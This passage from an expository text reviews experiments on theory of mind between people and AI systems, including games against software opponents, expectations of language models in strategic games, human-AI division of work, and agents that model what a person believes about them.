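For each order of reasoning in this table, there is a habit that produces the same moves. For example, someone who never moves, perhaps out of laziness, looks like a third-order reasoner.

Researchers use Bayesian model selection to choose between explanations. They write each strategy as a model that gives a probability for every move, then find which model makes the player's actual moves most probable. They update the probability of each model after every move, as Anne did for Sally's level in rock-paper-scissors. If a hider moves both after being found and after being missed, order 1 becomes the most likely of the four.

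But if the researchers included "always move" as a fifth candidate, it would tie with order 1, and more rounds would never separate them. In practice, models of theory of mind usually remember more than one round, which helps distinguish them from simple habits. Suppose the seeker has looked left in nine of the last ten rounds but right in the latest one. An order-0 hider who tracks frequencies still expects left and hides on the right, while a hider with the matching habit reacts only to the latest round and hides on the left.

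The method also has to account for differences in flexibility between models. It averages each model's performance over all the model's allowed settings, so a model that could fit almost any sequence gains little from fitting this one. A version called random-effects selection assumes that different people may use different strategies and estimates how common each one is. Slides from a keynote at ICAART (2020), a conference on agents and artificial intelligence, describe fitting this version to people's choices against software. The method can only pick the best of the strategies the researchers included.

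When researchers applied Bayesian model selection to matching pennies, many children and adults seemed to use theory of mind. But the method also often classified players as simply reacting to the previous round. It uses only the players' moves, so it can't show whether a player thought of the opponent as a person, a program or nothing in particular.

### Playing against software of a known order

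Researchers can set the order of theory of mind that a software opponent uses and see whether people adjust to it. In one experiment, 27 students at the University of Groningen played a version of Colored Trails in which two players take turns making offers and neither knows the other's goal. The students knew that their partner, Alex, was a computer player that tried to maximise its own score, but not that it would use zero-order theory of mind in eight of the 24 games, first-order in eight and second-order in eight.

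The researchers had a third-order agent observe the students' offers and estimate which order of reasoning they most resembled. The offers looked more like first- and second-order reasoning than zero-order reasoning. They looked significantly more like second-order reasoning when Alex was a second-order agent, but their resemblance to the other two orders did not depend on Alex's order. The students scored 60 points more than the zero-order Alex, 50 points less than the first-order Alex, and about the same as the second-order Alex. For comparison, reaching the goal earned a bonus of 500 points.

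So people used second-order reasoning against a partner they knew was a machine, within a few games and without being told that its reasoning had changed. But imitation could explain part of the result. A zero- or first-order Alex makes offers it predicts the student will accept, while a second-order Alex often opens with a greedy offer to change the student's expectations. A student who responded to greedy offers with greedy offers would also start to look like a second-order reasoner.

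The Mod game is a larger version of rock-paper-scissors. Players choose numbers arranged in a circle, and each number beats the one just below it. The larger circle makes it possible to distinguish orders of reasoning that would lead to the same move in rock-paper-scissors. Participants who knew they were playing second- and third-order software agents reasoned at up to the fourth order, and their results improved. They also adapted their order of reasoning to the agent's.

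Fourth-order reasoning is hard to reconcile with the story experiments, where most people had trouble with the third order. The structure of the game may explain the difference. Suppose again that players remember only the last round. A zero-order player expects the opponent to repeat its last number and picks the number one higher. By the same logic, a third-order opponent always plays four above its own last number, so a fourth-order player plays five above it. A person could make the same choice by noticing that the opponent keeps going up by four. The actual agents adapted as they played, so the pattern would have been less obvious, but each extra order in this game still only requires adding one.

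### An opponent or a slot machine

Unlike the students in Groningen, who knew that Alex was a program, the participants in a study by Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues were not told that their opponents were algorithms. The 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults each played 16 games of 60 rounds, with 1.3 seconds for each choice. In half the games, they believed they were playing hide-and-seek against another person, who hid behind a wall or a tree. In the other half, they believed they were choosing between two slot machines. Both versions used the same four opponents: three k-ToM agents, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and a simple program that favoured one side 65% of the time.

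Non-autistic participants lost to the first- and second-order agents when they thought they were gambling, but not when they thought they were playing a person. The information on the screen was equivalent in both versions, so the difference came from what participants believed about the opponent. Autistic participants lost to these agents in both versions. They did better than the non-autistic group against the zero-order agent, so they were clearly trying. Interviews afterwards showed that the two groups found the cover story equally believable.

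It is less clear that people reasoned more deeply when they thought their opponent was human. Estimates of depth, based on each person's sequence of choices, did not differ significantly between the two versions. Non-autistic participants showed modestly greater depth than autistic participants in hide-and-seek. The choices of most autistic participants fitted influence learning, which tracks how the opponent reacts without attributing beliefs to it.

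The comparison also leaves out the case that matters most here, a machine that people expect to have goals and respond to them. People don't expect a slot machine to have goals or notice what they do. Ruth knows her assistant is a machine, but she expects it to have a goal and respond to what she does, so in that respect it is more like the person behind the tree.

### What people expect of a language model

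Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, compared how people play against humans and against language models. In April 2024, 72 students played a three-player game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins £3. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude, and the instructions named both chatbots.

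The number a player picks reflects how deeply that player expects the others to reason. If both opponents pick 50, the player hits the target by picking about 29. If both opponents work that out and pick 29, the player hits it by picking about 16, and repeating this reasoning brings the number down toward 0. Zero is the only number that everyone can pick without anyone having a reason to change, so a player who expects perfect reasoning from both opponents should pick it.

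The students' average choice was 29 against other students and 23 against the language models. Half of them chose a lower number against the models, and 38% chose a higher one. The share who chose zero rose from 4% to 15%, which accounts for much of the difference.

The order of the games weakens this result. Every student played the humans first and the language models later, so some may have understood the game better when they played the models. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against humans was the first task. Without that session, the difference in average choice shrinks to about 4 points and is no longer statistically significant, although students still chose zero more often against the language models.

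Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the 11 students who chose zero against the models to explain why. Six said the models would be able to work out the answer, and four said the models would cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. So some people credit a language model with at least as much reasoning as a fellow student. But some students mentioned that the models would be familiar with such tasks. A student who expects a model to recall the answer from a textbook isn't attributing any beliefs about other players to it.

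The students who chose zero were wrong about the models, because ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Claude 2 both picked 50. They still won, since any number from 0 to 49 beats two opponents who pick 50, so the experiment gave them no reason to revise their expectations. Both models are far weaker than today's, and people's expectations have probably changed since then as well.

The paper also suggests that the best reasoners were the most likely to choose zero against the models. This is uncertain, because the difference was marginally significant and the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many zeros came from that group.

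### What a robot can see

People need some idea of what an AI can perceive before they can reason about what it believes about them. *Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) tested this with 155 people in four experiments. Participants watched videos of what they knew was a robot. The robot saw a ball go into one of two containers. An experimenter then drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other container. When the experimenter asked where the ball was, the robot pointed. The researchers tracked which of the robot's arms participants glanced at just before the arm moved, which showed where they thought the robot believed the ball was.

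When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who glanced at an arm expected the robot to point to the old location, as a person would. When the curtain was transparent, 4 of 10 expected the old location and 6 the new one, which is close to chance. They could see through the curtain but were not sure that the robot could.

In the second experiment, the containers made noises that would have let a human listener work out where the ball had gone. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people assumed the robot could hear them. However, they report that all eight glances went to the arm that, by their own key, means the robot had not heard, so the experiment can't show whether people made that assumption.

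People learned quickly from watching the robot. In the third experiment, it found the ball behind the opaque curtain or failed to find it behind the transparent one. At first, 26% of participants' predictions were correct, rising to 64% on the second trial and between 69% and 75% after that. With advance information about what the robot could perceive, 63% of predictions were correct, compared with 44% without it, but this difference could be due to chance. The information clearly helped only when the robot could see through the opaque curtain.

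These experiments test only first-order theory of mind, and they yielded few usable glances. But first-order errors can lead to second-order ones. If Ruth wrongly assumes that the assistant can read her email, she will expect it to know that she has heard about the failed save, and she will be wrong about what it thinks she believes. Thellman and Ziemke's third experiment suggests that she would learn more from a few surprises than from a description of the assistant's abilities.

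### Cooperating with a chatbot

In a repeated game, people can learn about a partner by watching what it does. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other got nothing. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. In three conditions the partner was a chatbot based on GPT-5.2, and in the fourth it was another participant. Anwar and Georgalos treat participants as knowing whether their partner was a chatbot or a person, and compare the results with earlier studies in which people cooperated less when they knew they faced an AI.

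Participants who could not chat with the AI cooperated in 49% of rounds. One chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. When participants could chat before every round with a human partner instead, cooperation was about 8 points lower than with the AI, though the difference was no longer clear by the last three games.

The strategies seemed to differ too. With a human partner, the most common was tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move), which accounted for 40% of participants, compared with none with the AI. With the AI, the most common was to cooperate whatever the partner did, which accounted for 40%, compared with 15% with a human.

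This could mean that people stop keeping track of an AI partner once they have talked to it. But here too, two strategies can produce the same moves. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation look identical with a partner who never defects. The AI began by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, so participants had few occasions to retaliate. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that their estimates can't cleanly separate the two strategies.

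Even if participants really did cooperate unconditionally, this would reveal little about how deeply they reason, because different reasoning can lead to the same moves. One participant may cooperate because the chatbot seems friendly. Another may cooperate because they think the chatbot expects them to and will punish anything else, which is a second-order thought.

Anwar and Georgalos also cite a review of 138 papers that found that people reason less about mental states, and cooperate less, when they face machines. But people can treat an AI differently from a human without believing anything different about it. In other games cited in the same paper, people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, yet they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. A player who defects against an AI may therefore think it reasons as deeply as a person would, but feel less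 guilty about exploiting it.

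## Experiments on how people divide work with a machine

Guilt and fairness also affect how people share out work. Ruth might hesitate to give a colleague the dullest part of a report but readily give it to an AI assistant. Someone who sees only who did which part can't tell whether she was being considerate, comparing abilities or thinking about what the assistant expects of her.

Ruth needs no theory of mind to split the work equally or to compare her abilities with the assistant's. If she predicts which job the assistant means to take, or thinks it has a low opinion of her writing, her reasoning is first-order. It is second-order only if she reasons about what the assistant thinks she believes or intends.

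### Fair shares and abilities

Wahn and Wiese (2025), in *Play fair*, used a task in which one person decides how to divide the work. Participants saw 19 circles, six of which lit up as targets, and clicked on the ones they intended to track, anywhere from none to all six. All the circles then turned grey and moved for 11 seconds, after which participants had to find their targets again. They gained a point for each correct choice and lost a point for each wrong one. Participants did 25 rounds alone, then 50 rounds in which a partner in another room tracked the targets they had not chosen.

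The partner was a program that did the tracking with human-like delays and no mistakes. Participants first briefly met an actor who posed as the partner and then left the building. Two of the 26 participants saw through the deception, leaving 24 for the analysis.

People tracked fewer targets with the partner than alone, and tracked them more accurately. Afterwards, 18 of the 24 wrote that they had tried to divide the targets equally out of fairness. They could follow this simple rule without considering what the partner thought.

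Wahn and Wiese compared these results with data from an earlier experiment in which 26 other people did the same task with a computer partner. Those people gave the computer more targets than they kept. Wahn and Wiese conclude that the preference for equal shares is specific to human partners. But the difference between the experiments in how many targets people handed over was not statistically significant (p = .074), and participants were not randomly assigned to the two experiments.

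People paired with a human most often thought their partner could track four targets, while those paired with a computer most often thought it could track more than six, although neither partner had made a mistake. If they had gone by ability alone, people who rated the computer this highly would have given it all six targets, but many kept some for themselves. In a later study, people handed over more targets when they had another task to do in the meantime, so some may have kept targets just to stay busy.

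The groups differed most clearly in which targets people gave away. Targets that start close together are easier to track, and people tended to keep those for themselves, but less so with the supposed human than with the computer (p = .013). Wahn and Wiese take this as a sign of consideration for the human partner, but the positions of the targets also fit two other explanations. Participants may have followed a rule such as "I'll take the left half and you take the right", which gives both partners targets that are close together. Or they may have worried that the partner would think they had left the hard ones on purpose, which is a second-order thought.

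When people do divide work by ability, their estimates of it can be inaccurate. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on three tasks, in varying order. The AI was scripted to be right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. For each of ten items per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They then estimated the AI's chance of getting the next item right and rated their confidence in themselves.

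People carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Those who ended a task rating it 10 points higher began the next task rating it about 3 points higher, even though they could not infer its accuracy at planning trips from its accuracy at grammar. If Ruth sees the assistant get her references wrong, she may trust it less with the code.

People also changed their minds about the AI slowly. At the start of each task, participants said what they would think of the AI if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 50% and would move to 55% after one right answer, or to 45% after one wrong answer, is giving the starting estimate as much weight as nine earlier answers. Bayes' rule determines how far that person should move after each answer the AI actually gives. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should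 have. Some of this gap may be measurement error, because careless answers to the hypothetical questions would also weaken the link between the expected changes and the real ones.

Other things being equal, rating the AI 10 points higher raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21%, while rating oneself 10 points higher lowered them by about 14%. Biswas and colleagues describe beliefs about the AI as the main influence on this choice, but in this analysis the two effects are fairly close in size.

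A person who compares two chances of success and picks the higher one would behave like this, without needing any theory of mind. The scripted AI had no opinion of the participants, and its answers didn't depend on what they did, so they would have gained nothing by thinking about its view of them.

How people divide work can also depend on what the worker enjoys. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), respondents act as managers and assign each of 315 tasks to a human worker or an AI. They see how much more or less accurate the worker would be than the AI, and how much the worker would enjoy the task compared with the usual work. A manager might give the worker a pleasant task that the AI would do better. An observer who saw only the assignment might wrongly conclude that the manager overrated the worker.

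### Not knowing whether the partner is a machine

Wahn and Wiese's participants thought a program was a person. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026), 2,234 people worked with either another participant or an AI, and learned which only at the end. Each pair had 40 minutes to write advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace with a chat window. The AI, built on GPT-4o, could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images. Every ten seconds it decided whether to do any of these.

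Ju and Aral measured delegation as the share of the text that a participant's partner wrote. It averaged 58% for AI partners and 50% for human partners. The average for human pairs would be 50% however they divided the work, because if one member writes 60% of the text, the other writes 40%. The AI figure is also hard to interpret, because the AI could start writing without a request. A participant whose AI partner wrote a lot unprompted could get a high delegation score without ever deciding to hand anything over.

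Other measures suggest that people did change how they worked. Those with an AI partner made far fewer edits themselves and sent 56% more messages. A larger share of those messages was about the task. They seem to have spent less time writing and more time telling the partner what to write.

After the task, 94.5% of people with an AI partner correctly said it was an AI. They had let it write about 6 percentage points more of the text than those who thought it was human, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p < .10), partly because no more than about 70 people failed to recognise the AI. Among people with a human partner, those who wrongly thought their partner was an AI let the partner write about 2 percentage points more than those who knew the partner was human, but this difference was also uncertain.

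In the second comparison, every partner was human, so the way an AI writes can't explain the difference. But people may have decided their partner was an AI because the partner wrote so much. Ju and Aral note that their analysis of recognition is correlational, and that people who are comfortable with AI may both recognise it more easily and work with it differently.

Ju and Aral also found that the AI wrote a larger share of the text, by 6.6 percentage points, in the three minutes after a participant praised its work than in the three minutes before. Praise had no clear effect of this kind in human pairs. They suggest that people discover what the AI can do and then give it more to do. However, the AI could read the chat, so the praise may have led it to write more without any decision by the participant.

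The results fit the idea that people were learning about abilities. Human-AI teams produced better text but worse images than human pairs, and people who delegated more text to the AI got better text.

None of this requires beliefs about beliefs, and participants had less need for them because they could message their partners. One participant wrote "I'll work on the headline and you handle the image", which settles who does what without any guessing. Ju and Aral had a language model sort the 182,607 messages into types, such as task-related and social. One way to look for higher-order theory of mind in these data would be to sort the messages again by whether the writer mentions what the partner thinks or expects.

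### When the machine tries to predict the person

If the partners can't talk, one may have to predict the other. *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) tested whether an AI that predicts a person makes a better partner than one that doesn't.

A medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building, without communicating. Each room has a size, a distance from the entrance and a level of fire. Larger rooms hold more victims. The firefighter can rescue

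40 − fire − 0.05 × distance

victims, and the medic can rescue

70 − 5 × fire − 0.1 × distance.

If the firefighter and the medic choose the same room, the firefighter holds back the flames, so the medic loses only 1 victim per unit of fire instead of 5. But they can't rescue more people than the room contains.

Suppose both rooms have a fire of 5 and a distance of 100. The firefighter can rescue 30 people. The medic can rescue 35 alone, or 55 with the firefighter's help. The best choice then depends on the size of the rooms:

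| Size of each room | Victims in each room | Rescued if both choose the same room | Rescued if they choose different rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 75 | 75 | 65 |
| 350 | 57 | 57 | 65 |

The task had 90 rounds. In a third of them, the team did best if both players chose the same room, and in another third if they chose different rooms. In the rest, one room was the better choice for each player regardless of what the other did. Players had to learn this from the results, because nobody gave them the formulas.

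The AI partners learned through instance-based learning, a theory of how people make decisions from experience. The learner stores each experience as an instance, which records the situation, the action and the result. To value an option, it averages the results of its stored instances, giving more weight to those that come to mind more easily:

value of an option = Σ (weight of instance × result of instance)

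An instance comes to mind more easily if it is recent, has occurred often, or resembles the current situation. Random noise imitates the unreliability of human memory. Suppose the learner has chosen a room like this one twice, rescuing 40 people one round ago and 60 people four rounds ago. With Seow and colleagues' settings and no noise, the recent instance has a weight of about 0.88 and the older one 0.12. The learner therefore expects to rescue about 42 people, whereas the plain average is 50.

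Seow and colleagues built two partners on this basis. The simple agent learns how well its own choices turn out and ignores its partner. The predicting agent assumes that its partner is a simple agent, and works as follows:

1. It keeps a copy of the simple agent, which it supplies with the partner's experiences, and uses the copy to predict which room the partner will choose.
2. It looks up how well each of its own options has turned out when combined with that choice, and picks the better one.
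3. After the round, it stores both players' choices with the result, and corrects its copy using what the partner actually did.

Seow and colleagues call the simple agent level 1 and the predicting agent level 2, because their level 0 is a player who chooses at random. But the simple agent has zero-order theory of mind, because it ignores its partner, and the predicting agent has first-order at most, because it never considers what its partner expects of it. Even a clear success would have shown only that an AI gains from predicting people, not that it gains from second-order reasoning.

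In simulations, the best team paired a simple agent with a predicting agent, and its advantage came mainly from the rounds where the two had to separate. Two agents of the same kind did badly in those rounds, which is consistent with the odd-even pattern in level-k reasoning.

The experiment with people did not repeat this result. Seow and colleagues gave 194 people one of four kinds of partner and scored each round from 0, for the worst possible result, to 1, for the best:

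| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.86 |
| Simple agent | 0.65 |
| Predicting agent | 0.64 |
| Random | 0.54 |

Results with the optimal partner show that a better partner could have raised the score by about another 0.2, but the predicting agent achieved none of this gain.

Seow and colleagues hid the partner's choices from participants so that people would behave like simple agents, which made it practically a one-player game for them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people reason recursively about an AI. Participants also had no financial reason to coordinate, because their bonus depended only on the rounds in which one room was better whatever the partner did.

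The predicting agent probably failed because it predicted people poorly. By the end of the experiment, its copy of the simple agent matched people's choices at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the two players need to separate, the agent goes to the room it predicts the person will leave free. If a third of its predictions are wrong, the two will end up in the same room about a third of the time, however accurately the agent represents the payoffs.

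Seow and colleagues then adjusted the copy's settings to fit each person, such as how quickly memories fade and how much the fire matters. The adjusted copy matched 80% of choices by the fifth block of three rounds. When they paired people's recorded choices with a predicting agent that used the adjusted settings, the team did better in the rounds that required separating.

This supports their explanation, but it probably makes the agent look better than it would be in practice. They chose the settings using the same choices that the agent then had to predict, whereas a real partner would have to work out the settings while playing. The recorded choices also couldn't change in response to the new partner. A person who starts getting better results from one room may go there more often, which would change what the agent has to predict.

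Seow and colleagues also suggest that some participants thought about their partner anyway. A medic might guess that the firefighter would head for the larger room, and so go to the smaller one. The predicting agent would mispredict this medic's choice because it assumes that people ignore it. The medic could not have checked the guess, because the partner's choices were hidden, and the study did not directly measure how many participants made one.

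### Showing each partner what the other can do

The predicting agent had to infer what a person would do next from their choices. The partners could instead tell each other what they are good at. In *Interaction of Thoughts* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), 40 students and an AI labelled pictures that the researchers had blurred, rotated, reduced to outlines or otherwise distorted. Some distortions were harder for the AI and others for people.

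The system describes ability with entries that each give who does the job, the kind of picture, and how accurate they are. The person and the AI each list the kinds of picture on which they estimate that the person does better. The system then combines the two lists in one of two ways.

Suppose the student lists pictures with an altered texture and only their edges showing, while the AI lists pictures with an altered texture and added noise. The first method keeps only what the two entries share, so the student gets every picture with an altered texture. The second method combines all the conditions, which would leave only pictures with all three. But if that combination matches neither entry, as here, the system uses the student's own entry. The second method therefore adopts the AI's entry only when it is a narrower version of the student's.

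Students first labelled 120 pictures alone and saw the correct answers. In a second session, they labelled 180 pictures with the AI's help, while a warning sign marked the pictures on their own list. In a third session, they labelled another 180 while the sign marked the pictures on the combined list. They could revise their list every 30 pictures.

Accuracy was higher with the combined list than with the student's own list. Labelling was over 30% faster than when students worked alone. Everyone did the three sessions in the same order, at least a day apart, so practice may have contributed. He and colleagues say a pilot study showed that they could ignore the effect of practice.

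Students using this system could see on the screen where the AI considered them better than itself, so they had much less need to guess its opinion from its behaviour. If Ruth had such a list, she could see that the assistant doesn't expect her to be the better writer, and overrule it.

After the sessions, students rated how well they understood the AI's abilities, how well they knew when each partner was likely to make mistakes, and how confident they were in the division of work. Their confidence was higher with the combined list (4.97 on a 7-point scale) than with their own list (4.33). None of the questions covered what students thought the AI believed about their abilities.

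A robot can also show its abilities through what it does. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) designed a robot that helps a person collect the items on a shopping list. Only the person knows the list, and neither partner can pick up everything. The robot estimates what the person can pick up, and also what the person thinks the robot can pick up. It gets an extra reward when the second estimate is close to what the robot can actually pick up.

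The reward depends on how much the two sets of probabilities overlap. Suppose the robot can pick up a bottle 20% of the time, but the person thinks it can 90% of the time. The overlap is the smaller chance of success plus the smaller chance of failure, or 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If the person sees the robot fail and lowers the estimate to 30%, the overlap rises to 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. The robot can therefore gain by failing on purpose, so that the person learns to leave the bottle to someone else. In an experiment with 28 people, teams using this method earned higher rewards, and people reported more trust in the robot.

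### Asking people what the machine thinks of them

Researchers could measure what people think a machine believes about them directly, by asking them to rate their agreement with statements such as "The robot knows what I am good at" and "The robot knows what I intend to do". Agreeing with the statement about skills requires only first-order theory of mind, while agreeing with the one about intentions requires second-order theory of mind.

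Such ratings would measure how accurate people consider the robot, but not what they think it believes. Someone who disagrees that the robot understands their abilities may think it overrates or underrates them, and the difference affects how work is divided. If the assistant underrates Ruth's writing, it will probably start writing the chapter itself, and if it overrates her coding, it may leave the code to her.

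It would be better to ask participants for a number. In Biswas and colleagues' study, participants estimated how likely the AI was to answer the next item correctly. Researchers could instead ask, "How likely does the AI think you are to answer the next item correctly?" They could compare each reply with the AI's actual estimate and with the person's confidence in their own answer. If the replies simply tracked people's confidence, people would probably be assuming that the AI sees them as they see themselves.

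That question is still first-order. A second-order question would be what the AI thinks the person is about to do, or what it thinks the person believes about its abilities. Asking could prompt people to consider something they would otherwise have ignored, so some participants should choose their job before they hear the question.

Researchers would also need to test whether people act on these beliefs. They could change what the AI thinks of a person while keeping both partners' real abilities the same. Suppose Ruth and the assistant have the skills from the earlier example and must each choose between writing and coding at the same time. Researchers could, for example, compare Ruth's choice when she knows the assistant has seen her best chapter with her choice when she knows it has seen only her hurried notes.

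In the other comparison, the assistant knows how well Ruth writes, but chooses its task based on what it expects her to do. This morning she told it that she would code, but she has since decided to write and has sent a message saying so. Either the message arrives, or it fails and only Ruth knows that it failed. If it fails, the assistant still thinks she intends to code, so it will write, and she should go back to coding.

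| What guides Ruth's choice | Does it change if the assistant has seen only her notes? | Does it change if her message fails? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule, such as always taking the first job | No | No |
| How good each of them is at each job | No | No |
| What the assistant thinks of her skills (first-order) | Yes | No |
| What the assistant thinks she intends (second-order) | Not for this reason | Yes |

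A change in the last column would be good evidence of second-order reasoning but not proof, because Ruth might just be following the rule "if a message fails, keep to the last plan that got through". Researchers would therefore need to record her choice and also ask her what the assistant expects.

The experiments would also have to make the assistant's mistake obvious. If Ruth only suspects that the assistant underrates her writing, she is right to keep writing, and her choice will look the same as if she had never thought about how it rates her writing.

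## Agents that model what the person thinks they think

Early in a long session, Ruth tells an AI assistant to use last year's figures in every chart. Hours later, when that message is no longer in the assistant's context, she writes, "Do the last chart the same way." An assistant that models only what Ruth wants might guess at her meaning, but a second-order agent could infer that she thinks it still has her instruction and tell her that it doesn't.

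To do this, the agent has to estimate a belief it can't observe, and then decide what to say or do about it.

### Reading a belief from someone's movements

*Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) describes a robot that forms a belief about a person's model of the robot. The robot could ask the person, but that would be intrusive. It could also assume a first impression and work out how each thing the person sees would change that impression. Brooks and Szafir call this an open-loop model because nothing the person does feeds back into it. If the assumed first impression is wrong, or the person was looking elsewhere, the robot won't detect the error.

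They wanted to infer the person's view from the person's actions instead. For example, a robot arm might be packing a box beside a walkway. Someone who is sure the arm will stay over the box walks close to it, while someone who thinks it might swing out leaves more room, even if both are heading for the same door.

To test the idea, they had 102 people steer a character across a grid, past a virtual robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased the participant. Participants learned in advance which of these it would do and had to pass a short check, so the researchers knew what each person believed. The program rated how sensible the person's moves would be under each of the four beliefs and picked the belief that fitted best.

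The program's estimate was right 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of its errors confused the two robots that people can safely pass at close range (the still one and the one with a fixed goal) or the two that they can't. People's paths were therefore better evidence of whether they considered the robot safe than of what they thought it was trying to do. The estimate also didn't help the program guess where the person was going. The program did no better than a version that assumed people treat the robot as a fixed obstacle.

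The robot in this experiment did not use its estimate, but Brooks and Szafir suggest that a robot could use one to find and correct errors in a person's view of it.

### A learner that corrects its teacher

Callaghan and colleagues built an agent that does this in their card-sorting lesson. The cards differ in colour, fill, number and shape, with three possible values of each. Each rule uses one of these features. For example, a rule might put red cards in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2 and green cards in either. The teacher places one card at a time, and the learner responds by stating what it believes. When the teacher is sure that the learner knows the rule, the teacher tries to end the lesson. If the learner doesn't know it yet, the lesson continues.

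Teachers can easily overestimate how much the cards they show have taught. If every red card has been a diamond and every blue card an oval, the learner can't tell whether the rule is about colour or shape, but a teacher who is thinking about colour may not notice. Callaghan and colleagues attribute this to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge by resemblance and so attend to the features that look like the rule. They say confirmation bias may also contribute, by leading teachers to expect statements about the rule they have in mind.

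The learner looks for such a mistake as follows:

1. It keeps several models of the teacher, with different degrees of bias. Each includes what that teacher would think the learner has picked up so far.
2. When the teacher places a card, the learner raises the probability of the models that predicted it.
3. For each feature the rule might have, it compares its own probability with the one that each modelled teacher attributes to it.
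4. It calculates whether the gap is worth mentioning:

value of commenting = own probability × Σ (probability of the teacher model × probability that this teacher attributes to the learner × gap)

Suppose the learner gives "the rule is about shape" a probability of 0.5. The learner is 80% sure that the teacher is biased and puts the learner's probability at 0.9, and 20% sure that the teacher correctly puts it at 0.5. The gap is 0.4 for the biased teacher and zero for the accurate one, so the value is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the biased teacher had put the learner at 0.1 instead, the gap would still be 0.4, but the value would be only 0.016. The value is therefore large mainly when the teacher overestimates the learner.

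If the value is below a set threshold, the learner makes only a confidence statement, which begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if" and names a feature that the learner would learn a lot from resolving. If the value is above the threshold, the learner first makes an understanding statement about what the teacher seems to be trying to teach, and then says what else is still possible. The learner uses the I-POMDP only to track beliefs, not to plan ahead, which avoids most of the computation.

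The table paraphrases what two learners said to a simulated, biased teacher. The rule was about shape, with diamonds in bin 1 and ovals in bin 2.

| Step | Zero-order learner | Second-order learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not sure whether the class is colour | Not sure whether the class is colour |
| 5 | Thinks the class is shape | You seem to be teaching me that the class is shape, but colour is still possible |
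| 7 | Thinks the class is shape | You seem to be teaching me that the class is shape, but fill is still possible |
| 23 | Thinks diamonds go in bin 1 | You seem to be teaching me that diamonds go in bin 1, but it could be squiggles |
| 31 | Thinks ovals go in bin 2 | You seem to be teaching me that ovals go in bin 2, but it could be squiggles |

At step 7, the zero-order learner sounds as if it has nearly finished. The second-order learner tells the teacher to place a card that rules out fill. Both lessons were still going at step 31, so the example shows what the comments are like but not whether they help.

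Callaghan and colleagues analysed lessons by 30 people, who each taught three learners in varying order. One was the second-order learner. The other two were zero-order learners that sometimes made two confidence statements at once, so that the second-order learner would not differ from them simply by saying more. One did this whenever the second-order model would have made two statements, and the other did it at random.

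The main measure was how informative each card was, as a share of the most informative card available at that point. After double statements, people chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for the other two. They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others. Neither their confidence that the learner understood nor the length of the lesson clearly changed. They needed somewhat fewer cards with the second-order learner than with the zero-order learner that copied its timing, but the overall difference among the three was only marginal.

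To isolate timing, the researchers looked at the cards people placed after single statements. The second-order learner beat the random zero-order learner but not the other zero-order learner. This is less of a failure than it sounds, because the other zero-order learner used the second-order model's timing and also beat the random one.

It is harder to tell why the content of the learner's messages helped. "You seem to be teaching me shape, but it could be fill" names both the likely answer and a specific alternative. A learner with no model of the teacher could do the same by saying "I think it's shape, but it could be fill". The experiment didn't include a learner that always spoke this way, so part of the gain may come from the phrasing rather than from modeling the teacher.

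Unlike with Ruth's assistant, it is always clear who should correct whom with the card learner, because the learner knows what it believes and its teacher knows the rule. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for cases where both sides may be missing something. When a person does something the robot didn't predict, the robot says what it expected and asks about the difference. A language model then decides which of them lacks a fact, and the robot either updates its own plan or tells the person the missing fact. Finally, the person repeats the point back. The paper describes an experiment about hosting a dinner party but reports no results.

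### Moves that show where the agent is going

An agent can also correct or shape a person's beliefs without saying anything. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, give the example of a person and an AI who need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. They can see each other but can't talk. The hydrant is the nearest tool to the person. An AI that expects the person to go for it regardless will take the long route to the extinguisher. But if the person is watching, the AI can head for the hydrant and the person will respond by fetching the extinguisher, which is faster.

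The AI needs a model of how the person will interpret its moves. In Yu and colleagues' belief model, the person uses Bayes' rule to infer the AI's goal from its moves, much as the simulated cooks did in Bayesian Delegation. The goal they infer depends on what they consider normal behaviour. Researchers usually assume that everyone takes the shortest path. To check this, Yu and colleagues had 190 people play 30 games each on an 8-by-8 grid and told them which goal to reach. The shortest-path assumption predicted 45% of their moves in new data, while a neural network trained on people's moves predicted 79%. The researchers therefore assumed that people expect an AI to move as people do.

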